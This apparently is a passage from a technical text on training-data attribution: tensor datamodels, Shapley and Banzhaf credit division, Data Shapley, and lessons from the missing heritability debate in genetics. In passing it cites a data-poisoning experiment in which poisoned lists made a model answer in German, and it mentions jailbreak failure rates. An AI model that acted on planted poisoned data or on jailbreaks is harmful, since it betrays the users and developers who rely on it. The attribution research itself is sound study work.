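*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin et al., October 2026) proposes a method for modeling interactions among many units. The method relies on a distinction between two kinds of complexity. The interaction degree is the largest number of units that appear together in one term of the formula. The tensor rank is, roughly, the number of simple products needed to build the complete table of outcomes.

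If a question requires four facts from four sources, the outcome is x₁x₂x₃x₄. Its interaction degree is four, so a pairwise datamodel can't represent it exactly. But it is a single product, so its rank is one. The general formula with rank R is

predicted outcome = Σ_r (α_r1 + β_r1 x₁)(α_r2 + β_r2 x₂) … (α_rd + β_rd x_d),

where r runs from 1 to R. With 24 units and a rank of four, this has 192 parameters, while the complete table has 16.8 million entries. Heidari and colleagues prove that if each test question needs its own set of sources, the rank is never more than the number of questions, however many sources each question needs.

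Redundant sources can also have a simple structure. Suppose a question requires two facts, and two sources teach each one. The outcome is

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄).

This expression has nine terms when multiplied out, and its interaction degree is four. A second version of the method, called a tensor train, can represent it as a product of matrices. Each unit has one matrix for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and the prediction is the product of the chosen matrices in a fixed order. For this outcome, matrices no larger than 2 × 2 are enough if sources that teach the same fact are next to each other in the order.

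Heidari and colleagues tested the method on a task built to contain strong interactions. Each question starts with a number and applies three shifts in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Background data taught one of the shifts to every model. Three interchangeable groups of examples taught each of the other two, so a model needed at least one group for each. The 24 groups covered ten such sequences, and many groups served several sequences. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random subsets, with an inclusion rate of 50%, and tested the datamodels on 256 other subsets.

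They also tested joint removals, removing from the full dataset all the groups that taught one shift. In the table, an error of 1 on random subsets means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. The joint-removal error is in natural-log units of the probability of the correct answer.

| Datamodel | Error on random subsets | Error on joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.918 | 3.698 |
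| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Pairwise | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Up to three-way | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Up to three-way, few terms | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The tensor train had the lowest error on both tests. With 512 runs, both tensor methods predicted random subsets better than any other method did with all 1,024. Joint removals were still hard to predict. An error of 1.395 means the predicted probability was typically wrong by a factor of about four, compared with about 15 for the linear datamodel.

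Datamodels with lower error on random subsets didn't always predict removals better. The three-way datamodel with few terms predicted random subsets much better than the linear one, but its error on joint removals was more than twice the linear one's, and larger than that of a formula that only counted the groups. Random subsets had about 12 of the 24 groups, while joint removals left nearly all the other groups in place, so the datamodels had to extrapolate, which can cause large errors in flexible formulas.

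In a 12-group version of the task, two groups taught each required shift, so leaving any one group out of the full dataset had no effect, although the model couldn't answer without some of the groups. Heidari and colleagues used the datamodels to search for sets of three groups that were useful together. With 160 runs, the tensor train scored 0.76 and the three-way datamodel scored 0.32, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With 48 or 64 runs, the three-way datamodel scored higher than the tensor train.

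The tensor train also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of which groups taught which shift, which they used to propose an order for the matrices. An investigator with real data may not know which sources are redundant. A third tensor method, which arranges the units in a tree, had an error of 0.766 on random subsets, worse than the linear datamodel.

The gains were smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. In one test, they used 88 combinations of ten document groups to teach Qwen2-7B associations between sports and kinds of music. The linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in new combinations, the pairwise one 56.5%, and the sum-of-products version 66.8%. That is a useful improvement, but it depended on how they fitted the sum-of-products model. Keeping the best of eight fits gave 61.6%, while averaging several fits gave as much as 73.4%.

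In other tests, the advantage was small or absent. For a news classifier, the tensor train's median error in estimating the groups' main effects was 0.163, compared with 0.170 for the linear datamodel. When the units were example problems in a prompt for grade-school math, the kernel datamodel did slightly better than the tensor methods at the larger of two sample sizes. Better predictions also did not always lead to better choices of data. In the 24-group task with 1,024 runs, the tensor train picked three groups that taught all the required shifts for eight of the ten sequences, while the three-way and kernel datamodels succeeded for all ten. Investigators should therefore fit linear, pairwise and kernel datamodels before trying a tensor method, and compare them all on the same held-out runs.

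Interactions can exist even where linear datamodels fit very well. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed Ilyas and colleagues' 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers without training any new ones. It fitted boosted trees, a series of small decision trees each correcting the errors of those before it, and extracted the strongest interactions for 60 test photos. The redundant groups were usually training photos that looked very much alike. The synergistic groups often combined photos with different features, sometimes from different classes, which together helped the classifier separate one class from another.

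These examples show what to look for, but not how much the interactions matter. Butler and colleagues didn't report how much variance the interactions explained on CIFAR-10 or confirm the interactions by retraining classifiers without particular groups. They also acknowledge that their rule for identifying synergy is imperfect. For one frog photo, it selected bird photos that were actually redundant.

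Boosted trees can also miss interactions. They find an interaction most easily when the variables in it have effects of their own, and they did worse in simulations without such effects. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two sources is present. At an inclusion rate of 50%, neither source has any effect on average, so splitting first on either one would not improve a tree's fit, and a linear datamodel would explain none of the variance.

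### Whole interventions as units

The units don't have to be data. A developer can let x_i record whether training used a particular filter, reward signal or fine-tuning set, and fit a datamodel that predicts v(S) for any combination of interventions. For eight interventions, a full factorial design of 256 runs gives a complete table, which makes the regression unnecessary. The interaction among the interventions in any set A, with all the others absent, is then

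I(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B),

where the sum covers every subset B of A, including A itself and the empty set, and |A| is the number of interventions in A. For two interventions, this is the formula for the interaction given at the start. For three, it is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

A complete table is realistic when each run is short. For the news classifier, Heidari and colleagues divided the training data into eight groups and fine-tuned a small language model on all 256 combinations. They repeated this for six adapter sizes with three seeds each, making 4,608 runs.

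If 256 runs are too many, a datamodel can estimate the missing entries. In an eight-group version of the shifts task, Heidari and colleagues fitted each method to half the table and used it to predict the rest. The tensor train's error was 0.041, compared with 0.230 for the three-way datamodel and 0.259 for the kernel. A pairwise datamodel for eight interventions has 37 coefficients, so 64 well-chosen runs are enough to fit one, although it can't represent interactions among three or more.

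Using every run for every estimate also reduces noise. Let s again be the standard deviation between runs. A pairwise interaction estimated from four single runs has a standard error of 2s. Averaged over the settings of the other six interventions, it has a standard error of at best s/2 from 64 runs and s/4 from the complete table. With the noise Chang and colleagues found in jailbreak failure rates, these standard errors would be 6.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. But the average may not apply to the recipe a developer plans to use, because the interaction between two interventions can depend on a third.

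Most developers care about recipes close to the full one, and random sampling rarely produces them. Of the 256 combinations of eight interventions, only nine include at least seven. Developers should therefore separately train models with the full recipe and with each removal they are seriously considering, and leave these runs out when fitting the datamodel. If the datamodel predicts these runs badly, developers should rely on the runs' measured results instead.

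As with any ablation, developers have to decide in advance what replaces an absent intervention. If two stages can run in either order, the datamodel also needs a variable for which one comes first, and the runs have to include both orders.

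## Dividing credit when effects do not add

As the invented sycophancy example showed, dividing a total effect among interventions that interact requires a rule, and the data don't determine which one to use. Several reasonable rules exist, and they can disagree even about whether an intervention helped.

### One total, three divisions

In the toxic-data experiment by Li and colleagues, toxicity was 49.50 with neither the data filter nor DPO, 41.40 with the filter alone, 27.45 with DPO alone and 38.86 with both. Together, the two measures lowered toxicity by 10.64 points. Here are three ways to divide that total:

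| Rule | Filter | DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the filter first | −8.10 | −2.54 | −10.64 |
| Add DPO first | +11.41 | −22.05 | −10.64 |
| Shapley value | +1.66 | −12.30 | −10.64 |

"First" refers to the order in which developers add the measures to their recipe. During training, the filter always acts before DPO.

Adding the filter first gives a fair account when developers started with neither measure and introduced filtering before DPO. Adding DPO first suits a team that already used DPO when it began filtering and wants to know what filtering changed.

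The Shapley value averages each intervention's effect over the two orders. It is useful when someone has to divide the 10.64 points and has no reason to prefer either order. But it assigns the filter 1.66 points, an effect no engineer could observe, because the filter's actual effect is far from that both with DPO and without it. An engineer who concluded from this figure that filtering hardly matters would be wrong in both cases.

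### The Shapley value and its relatives

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. For n interventions, the share of intervention i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other interventions. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the interventions in S come before i. Another way to calculate the same number is to start with i's effect alone, then add half of each two-way interaction that includes i, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In the toxicity example, the filter gets its separate effect of −8.10 plus half of the 19.51-point interaction.

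The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the total, v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two interventions with the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an intervention that changes nothing in any combination gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the outcome is a weighted sum of two others, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those two.

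Linearity is convenient when the outcome is an average over test questions, but it is harder to defend as a requirement of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping linearity allows other rules, including one that gives an equal share to every player that has any effect.

The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency instead. It averages i's effect over all combinations of the other interventions with equal weight:

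β_i = (1/2^(n−1)) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf value is the main effect from a full factorial design, and also the coefficient in a linear datamodel with an inclusion rate of 50%. With two interventions, it equals the Shapley value. With more, the Banzhaf values usually don't sum to the total effect, but they are less sensitive to noise than Shapley values. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) calculated both values for 20 training images, repeating the calculation with five random seeds. The average rank correlation between repeats was 0.856 for Banzhaf and 0.038 for Shapley.

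The Shapley value is noisier than the Banzhaf value because it puts a lot of weight on a few comparisons. With eight interventions, a quarter of the weight is on two of the 128 comparisons, the intervention's effect in the bare recipe and its effect in the full one. If a developer trains all 256 combinations once and the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard error is 0.28s for a Shapley value and 0.125s for a Banzhaf value. The difference is therefore much less serious for a few interventions than for thousands of images. The Banzhaf value's greater stability also didn't always make it more useful, since it was better than the Shapley value at finding mislabeled examples in eight of Wang and Jia's 13 datasets but worse in four.

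Neither value shows how interventions interact. Suppose three interventions together raise the rate of some behavior from 0% to 100%, either because all three are necessary or because any one is enough. Each intervention has a Shapley value of 33.3 percentage points in both cases, but removing one eliminates the behavior in the first case and has no effect in the second.

Interaction indices distinguish the two cases. For a pair of interventions, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the pair's interaction over the settings of all the other interventions. They differ only in their weights, as the Shapley and Banzhaf values do. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares these indices with two designed to sum to the total. The table applies all four to the example, with no interactions larger than pairs allowed for the last two.

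| Measure | All three necessary | Any one enough | Sums to 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each intervention | 33.3 | 33.3 | Yes |
| Banzhaf value, each intervention | 25 | 25 | No |
| Shapley interaction index, each pair | +50 | −50 | No |
| Banzhaf interaction index, each pair | +50 | −50 | No |
| Shapley–Taylor, each intervention / each pair | 0 / +33.3 | 100 / −66.7 | Yes |
| Faith-Shap, each intervention / each pair | −16.7 / +50 | 83.3 / −50 | Yes |

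All the interaction indices keep versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. The Shapley interaction index loses efficiency because the individual Shapley values already add up to the total. Shapley–Taylor restores efficiency by assigning all larger interactions to the largest groups it allows, here the pairs. Faith-Shap fits the closest approximation that uses only individual terms and pairs, with the total held fixed. However, its values depend on the largest group size allowed and can be hard to interpret. For example, it gives each necessary intervention −16.7 points here, although none of them ever lowers the outcome.

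All these calculations require v(S) for many combinations. Heidari and colleagues showed that a fitted tensor datamodel can estimate Shapley, Banzhaf and interaction values without further training.

### Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. The players are examples or whole data sources, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on S. Ghorbani and Zou rejected leave-one-out as a measure of value because it doesn't meet their fairness conditions. For example, it can assign zero value to each of two duplicates, whereas the Shapley value divides their joint effect between them.

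Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a few large subsets of the data as players, which limits the number of models to train. They usually set the prediction of a model with no training data to zero and suggested the average outcome as an alternative. This choice affects every share, because the shares must sum to the difference between that prediction and the prediction of the model trained on all the data.

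Retraining on many subsets is impractical for large language models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead divide the credit within each training step and add up the results over a single run. Within a step, v(S) is the change in test loss if only the examples in S had contributed to the update. To first order, these contributions add, so example i simply gets −η g_val · g_i, the learning rate times the match between its gradient and that of the test loss. A second-order version adds

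(η²/2) g_iᵀ H Σ_j g_j,

where the sum covers the batch. This assigns example i half of its interaction with each other example, so near-copies in the same batch reduce one another's credit.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with the Pile, a large collection of text. The first-order version took little longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The values are useful for finding bad data, but the experiment doesn't test whether the size of each text's share of credit is right.

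The single-run method leaves out interactions between steps because each step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, whichever examples are in S. A dataset therefore gets no credit or blame for making a later dataset useful or harmful. The shares describe how the loss fell during one run, but not how a model would have turned out without the data.

### Criticisms and replies

Most of the criticism of Shapley values concerns a different use, in which the players are a model's input features and the values explain one prediction. The popular tool SHAP approximates these values. It calculates the worth of a set of features by fixing those features and averaging the model's output over possible values of the rest.

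The averaging in Shapley values can credit the wrong feature. Consider a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −5 when the second is 0 and 3 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the second is irrelevant, because changing it would leave the output at 1. Yet the Shapley value for that input is 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such reversals can occur and warned that they would mislead decision makers.

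Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), the critics whose example this is, later argued in *The Explanation Game* that the fault lies in how SHAP values a set of features, not in the Shapley value. This supports using the Shapley value for training attribution, where v(S) is the measured outcome of a model trained with exactly the interventions in S, so an intervention that has no effect in any combination always gets zero credit.

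Other criticisms do apply to training. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value averages many effects and doesn't correspond to any particular action. The filter's 1.66 points are an example. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a similar complaint from Verdinelli and Wasserman, who say that the size of a Shapley value doesn't match any tangible property. Defenders can answer that the value was designed to divide a total, not to predict the effect of an action. That answer is fair, but it doesn't justify using the value to decide which intervention to drop.

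*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds that the calculation can include combinations that shouldn't count. In training, reinforcement learning without SFT might be one. One remedy is to average only over permitted orders, such as those with SFT first. This gives up symmetry, and if only one order is permitted, the result matches a cumulative ladder. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric version of Data Shapley for markets in AI models. Such values depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the order, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

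Shapley values can also be poor guides to selecting data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test that covers three subjects equally. If each owner has data on a different subject, any two owners together provide two thirds of the possible score. If instead the first two owners have the same data on two subjects and the third has data on the remaining one, the first two together still provide two thirds, but the first and third together provide the full score. Each owner's Shapley value is one third in both situations, so the values can't show which pair to choose.

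Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, without any assumptions about v, no method that uses only Shapley values can reliably beat random guessing at comparing two datasets. But Shapley values work well for separating clean data from bad data when replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that outcomes of real training aren't arbitrary. They calculate Shapley values for simpler outcomes, such as whether a model answers one test question correctly, and then combine them with a formula that gives less credit for redundant contributions. Their proof assumes that an example which helps with a question in one combination never hurts in another. They found few violations for individual training examples, but the toxicity filter violates the same assumption because it helps without DPO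 and hurts with it. Their reply therefore doesn't justify using Shapley values where interactions reverse an intervention's effect.

### When shares make sense

Epidemiologists face the same problem with attributable fractions. An exposure's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. In the lung-cancer study that Berrington de González and Cox discuss, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. Among people with both exposures, the attributable fraction for smoking is therefore (43.1 − 10.2)/43.1, or 76%. For asbestos it is (43.1 − 21.7)/43.1, or 50%, so the two fractions sum to 126%.

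The fractions can sum to more than 100% because some cases count toward both. If a case needs both exposures, removing either one would prevent it. If the risks had added, the fractions would have been 67% and 30%, which sum to 97%, the share of cases that the two exposures would have caused between them. The study's departure from additivity was not statistically significant, so its 126% is only an illustration. Clarke and colleagues' main experiment is a clearer example from training. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones eliminated the German answers, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. When interventions are redundant, the fractions can all be zero.

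In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers when it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed. One case is a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Each force can be calculated without the other, and the two add in the same units. Physics therefore determines which force contributed more, and nobody has to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

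A single training step comes close to this, because the gradients from each example add to make the update. For a small step, the examples' effects on the loss add too, so the first-order version of single-run Data Shapley has no interaction between examples to divide. But Sober's question concerns acceleration at one moment. It is harder to apportion credit for where the particle ends up if each force depends on where the other has already moved it. Training over many steps has the same difficulty, since each gradient depends on how earlier data changed the model's parameters.

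The comparison fits whole training stages even less well. DPO's contribution depends on the pretrained model, so an investigator cannot calculate it separately and then add it to the filter's contribution. Shares still make sense when measured effects are additive, as they nearly were when Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined knowledge editing with unlearning. In such cases the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and every order of adding the interventions give the same answer. Investigators should therefore check for interactions first, because they may not need to choose a rule.

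### What to report instead

Most attribution claims don't require dividing credit into shares. An investigator can report each simple effect and state the setting of the other intervention: "Filtering lowered toxicity by 8.10 points without DPO and raised it by 11.41 points with DPO." A developer can act on that with or without DPO. If the claim is about how filtering and DPO work together, the result to report is the interaction. In this example, DPO reduced toxicity by 19.51 points less when the developers had filtered the data.

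After an incident, people often want to know what would have prevented it. Marques-Silva and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter a prediction. The same idea works for training interventions, and it distinguishes two cases that the Shapley value does not. If three interventions were all necessary for a behavior, removing any one would have prevented it, but if any one was enough, all three would have had to be removed.

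Kumar and colleagues discuss a case with both kinds of cause. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are two thirds for the temperature and one sixth for each mutation. It is more informative to report that a different temperature would have prevented the long wings, while losing either mutation alone would have made no difference.

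To find the smallest preventive change, an investigator must set a threshold for the behavior and list the changes that developers could have made. If the highest acceptable toxicity score were 30, dropping the filter from the pipeline with both measures would have been enough, since the score without it was 27.45, but dropping DPO would not. Leave-one-out runs can identify any single change that works. If none does, the investigator must try removing pairs, starting with interventions that seem likely to be redundant.

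### Payment and responsibility

Shares are necessary when people have to divide a fixed amount of money or liability. Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue that data owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. In one of their tests, a Wikipedia article about a musician ranked around 142nd of roughly 320,000 texts by contribution to a newly written story about another musician, but around 20,900th by word overlap. This result supports the claim that influence extends beyond copying, but it doesn't determine what the influence is worth.

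Courts face similar questions. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Robert Strassfeld examines several things it could mean to say that one cause was more important than another, and asks whether such comparisons could help divide legal responsibility for harm. For a harmful model, causal share would be at most one consideration in assigning blame, since a supplier who concealed a known defect may deserve more blame than one who couldn't have foreseen the defect.

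The Shapley value is a reasonable default for dividing payments, because the shares sum to the total and suppliers whose data have identical effects receive equal amounts. But suppliers can manipulate it by splitting their datasets. Suppose two suppliers provide datasets that are both necessary, so each gets half of the payment. If one supplier splits its dataset into two parts that are both necessary, the calculation has three players and that supplier gets two thirds. Banzhaf values don't solve this. The total value for the supplier that split its dataset stays the same, but the other supplier's value falls by half, so dividing a fixed payment in proportion to these values still gives the first supplier two thirds.

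A contract therefore has to specify the players, the outcome, the starting point and the permitted orders. It also has to cover negative shares, since a supplier whose data made the model worse could otherwise owe money. The parties should agree on these terms before anyone calculates the values, while none of them knows which rule would earn them the most.

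## What the missing heritability debate teaches

Human geneticists faced the attribution problem before AI developers did. By 2008, they had identified many gene variants that affect traits such as height, but the variants' separate effects added up to only a small part of the variation that seemed to be inherited in families. Some researchers suspected that interactions explained the rest, but most of the gap for height and many other traits has since turned out to have other causes. The debate is still useful for thinking about training because it exposed several ways to mistake interactions for additive effects, or vice versa.

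### Heritability and the gap

A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Broad heritability covers all genetic differences, including interactions between variants. Narrow heritability covers only the additive part, the most variance that a weighted sum of people's variants can explain. Narrow heritability corresponds to the share of variance that a linear datamodel explains, with gene variants as the units. The total usually excludes variation due to known factors such as age and sex, as Visscher, Hill and Wray explain in *Heritability in the genomics era* (2008).

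Geneticists estimated heritability from relatives long before they could read DNA cheaply. Identical twins share all their variants and fraternal twins share about half. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins must be genetic. A common estimate is

heritability = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ),

where r_MZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and r_DZ is the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins.

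Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of variants, one at a time, in large numbers of people. If a variant has frequency f and each copy changes the trait by β, it explains 2f(1 − f)β² of the variance, and the contributions of independent variants add up. By 2008, researchers had found about 40 variants associated with height. Together these explained about 5% of the variance, while heritability estimates from family studies were around 80%. In a Nature article that year, Brendan Maher called the difference the missing heritability.

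Geneticists offered several explanations. The studies might have missed thousands of variants with effects too small to detect, or rare variants that they didn't measure. The family estimates might be too high, since relatives share environments as well as genes. Or the variants might interact, which geneticists call epistasis.

### Phantom heritability

Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, combined the last two explanations. The explained share of heritability is a fraction:

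explained share = additive heritability from known variants ÷ total additive heritability.

To find how much heritability they have explained, geneticists divide the heritability due to measured variants by the total heritability, which they have to infer from comparisons of relatives. Zuk and colleagues showed that interactions between genes inflate this estimate of the total.

The reason is that relatives share interactions in different proportions from single variants. Fraternal twins share half of the additive effects but only about a quarter of the pairwise interactions, because both twins need to have inherited both variants. Identical twins share everything. Let V_A be the additive share of the variance and V_AA the share from pairwise interactions. Leaving out all other influences, the twin formula gives

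2[(V_A + V_AA) − (½V_A + ¼V_AA)] = V_A + 1.5V_AA.

Narrow heritability should exclude interactions, but the twin formula counts interactions between two variants 1.5 times and those among three variants 1.75 times. Zuk and colleagues call the resulting gap phantom heritability, because discovering more variants will never close it.

A limiting-pathway model shows how large the error could be. In this model, a trait equals the smallest of several inputs, as when a shortage of one component limits how much of a product a cell can make. Each input is additive and depends on its own set of variants. Suppose there are four inputs, each 50% heritable, and siblings share half of the environmental influences. The trait correlation is then 62.4% for identical twins and 35.4% for fraternal twins, and the formula doubles the difference to give a heritability of 54.0%. The true narrow-sense heritability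 is 25.4%. A geneticist who had found every variant affecting the trait would therefore calculate that they explained only 47% of its heritability (25.4/54.0), and would go on looking for variants to explain the other 53%.

Real data often couldn't rule out such a model. For Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disorder, geneticists had found 71 regions of the genome that affect risk. These regions explain 21.5% of the heritability if their effects are additive, but 57.5% if the disease follows a limiting-pathway model with three inputs. Both models fit how common the disease is and how often it affects patients' siblings.

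Searching for the interactions directly wouldn't have settled the matter either. Zuk and colleagues considered two fairly common variants that each raise the risk of a disease 1.3-fold. A study would need about 4,900 people to have a 50% chance of detecting each variant, but about 450,000 to have the same chance of detecting their interaction. A study of 100,000 people could find all the important variants and almost no interactions, and its researchers might wrongly conclude that the effects were additive.

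Zuk and colleagues offered the model as proof that the error was possible. They didn't claim that interactions explained most of the missing heritability, and they expected geneticists to find many more variants. Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) found in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis in Complex Traits* that, for highly heritable traits, the model produces much phantom heritability only if relatives also share a large environmental influence. The case with four inputs assumes a shared environmental influence that accounts for 27% of the variance.

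### Additive variance from interacting genes

Four years earlier, Hill, Goddard and Visscher had argued in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008) that most genetic variance is additive even if genes interact a great deal. Part of their evidence came from 86 traits measured in Australian twins. The average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, exactly the two-to-one ratio expected from additive effects. Interactions raise this ratio and shared environments lower it, so the two could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues thought this unlikely. Zuk and colleagues replied that the twin correlations in their own models fell well within the range of those 86 traits.

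A later meta-analysis of twin studies found the two-to-one pattern in 69% of traits. In *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) point out that data consistent with an additive model don't show that the effects are additive. They also list exceptions to the pattern, including depressive disorder, for which the correlation between identical twins was more than twice that between fraternal twins.

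Hill and colleagues' theoretical argument is more relevant to training. In one of their models, two genes affect a trait only in combination. The first gene has versions B and b, and the second has versions C and c. The trait is highest in people with only B and C or only b and c, lowest in people with only B and c or only b and C, and halfway between in everyone else. So B raises the trait in some people and lowers it in others. The table shows how much of the genetic variance is additive when B and C are equally common.

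| Frequency of B and C | Additive share of genetic variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 0% |

The genes work the same way in every row. When C is rare, nearly everyone has c, so B nearly always lowers the trait and looks like a variant with a fixed effect. Most variants in natural populations have one rare version. The additive share for this model is 92% when averaged over the frequencies expected in a population of 1,000. A linear datamodel can fit well for the same reason, as the earlier calculation with two data sources showed.

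Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, accept the calculations behind such results but reject the conclusion some geneticists drew from them, that epistasis is unimportant. The standard analysis first fits a straight line, attributes to it all the variance it can explain, and attributes only the remainder to interactions. Additive variance is therefore large because of how geneticists define it.

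To demonstrate this, Huang and Mackay changed which effects the analysis fits first. In one version, they assumed dominance, in which one copy of a variant has the same effect as two. In another, they assumed that variants act only in pairs, which they chose at random. They applied both versions to the heights of 5,497 people, and each explained slightly more of the variance than the additive version did. By the usual reasoning, this would mean that additive effects are unimportant. Huang and Mackay don't believe that, and they call their alternative models useless in themselves. They argue that a good additive fit likewise doesn't show that dominance and interactions are unimportant.

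A cumulative ladder of ablations has the same problem, since the credit depends on what comes first.

Hill and colleagues could still be right about variance. Additive variance predicts how a herd will respond to selective breeding, and a breeder may not need to know how the genes work. Similarly, a linear model that explains 90% of the variation between training recipes may predict similar recipes well, but that doesn't show that the interventions work independently.

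### Where the missing heritability was

Researchers found much of the missing heritability for height by measuring the combined effect of many variants instead of trying to identify individual ones. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010), by Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, estimated that 294,831 common variants together explained 45% of the variance in height among 3,925 unrelated people. The method tests whether pairs of strangers who happen to be slightly more genetically similar are also closer in height. Most of the effects had already been in the data, but each was too small to pass a significance test by itself.

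Whole-genome sequencing then added rare variants. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They compared the heritability they found in DNA with an estimate from relatives in the same study. On average across 34 traits, DNA accounted for about 88% of that estimate, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from variants with a frequency below 1%. For 15 traits, the two estimates didn't differ significantly.

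| Estimate for height | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Variants identified by 2008 | About 5% |
| All measured common variants together, 2010 | 45% |
| Whole-genome sequencing | 71% |
| Relatives in the sequencing study | 88% |

The DNA-based estimates also limit how large phantom heritability can be. If two strangers share 1% more of their genome than average, they share only about 0.01% more of the possible pairs of variants, so interactions hardly affect the estimate. Zuk and colleagues made this point about Yang and colleagues' method and proposed a similar method. On average, DNA-based estimates reached 88% of the family-based ones. They would have leveled off at about half if phantom heritability were usually as large as in Zuk and colleagues' four-input example.

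This is good evidence against a large role for phantom heritability in these traits. But Wainschtein and colleagues used a model of family resemblance that already tried to remove non-additive effects, so their comparison doesn't test the simple twin formula. The 34 traits also didn't include Crohn's disease.

Some of the remainder is still unexplained. DNA accounted for only 34% of the relatives-based heritability of telomere length (the length of the protective ends of chromosomes) and about half of that for number of children. When Wainschtein and colleagues added variants rarer than one in 10,000, their estimate for number of children rose from 7.4% to 12.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the relatives-based 15.1%. They advise caution about this result because methods for such rare variants are not well understood. Other possible sources of the missing 12% include large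 rearrangements of DNA, parts of the genome absent from the standard reference, and interactions that their family model did not remove.

Geneticists also disagree about the estimates themselves. Another analysis of the UK Biobank, *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026), put the heritability of height at 74.4%, close to Wainschtein and colleagues' figure. But it found almost no contribution from rare variants to body mass index, whereas Wainschtein and colleagues detected one. *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies* (2026) reports that where people live can produce false associations with rare variants. For height, assortative mating (people having children with partners similar to themselves) seemed to be the stronger source of bias.

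Assortative mating can also change the totals. With one method, Wainschtein and colleagues first estimated the heritability of height from DNA at 86.2%, which would have closed nearly the whole gap with estimates from studies of relatives. Adjusting for assortative mating lowered the estimate to 70.2%.

The dispute over twins is harder to settle. The blog post *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* describes the relatives-based figures as a stand-in for twin studies, so the 88% isn't a direct comparison with twins. The newsletter article *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* objects that closer relatives also share more of their environment, so estimates based on them include an unknown amount of environmental influence. A reply quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* adds that the twin method counts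 interactions between genes and the family environment as narrow heritability. According to the reply, there is very little evidence for interactions between genes but substantial evidence for interactions between genes and environments, for example in educational attainment.

An unexplained remainder is therefore weak evidence of interaction. Suppose an unwanted behavior rises by 15 points in a new version of a model. The developers add each of five major changes separately to the old recipe, and each raises the behavior by 1 point. The other 10 points might come from interactions among the five, but they might also come from 30 minor changes that nobody tested.

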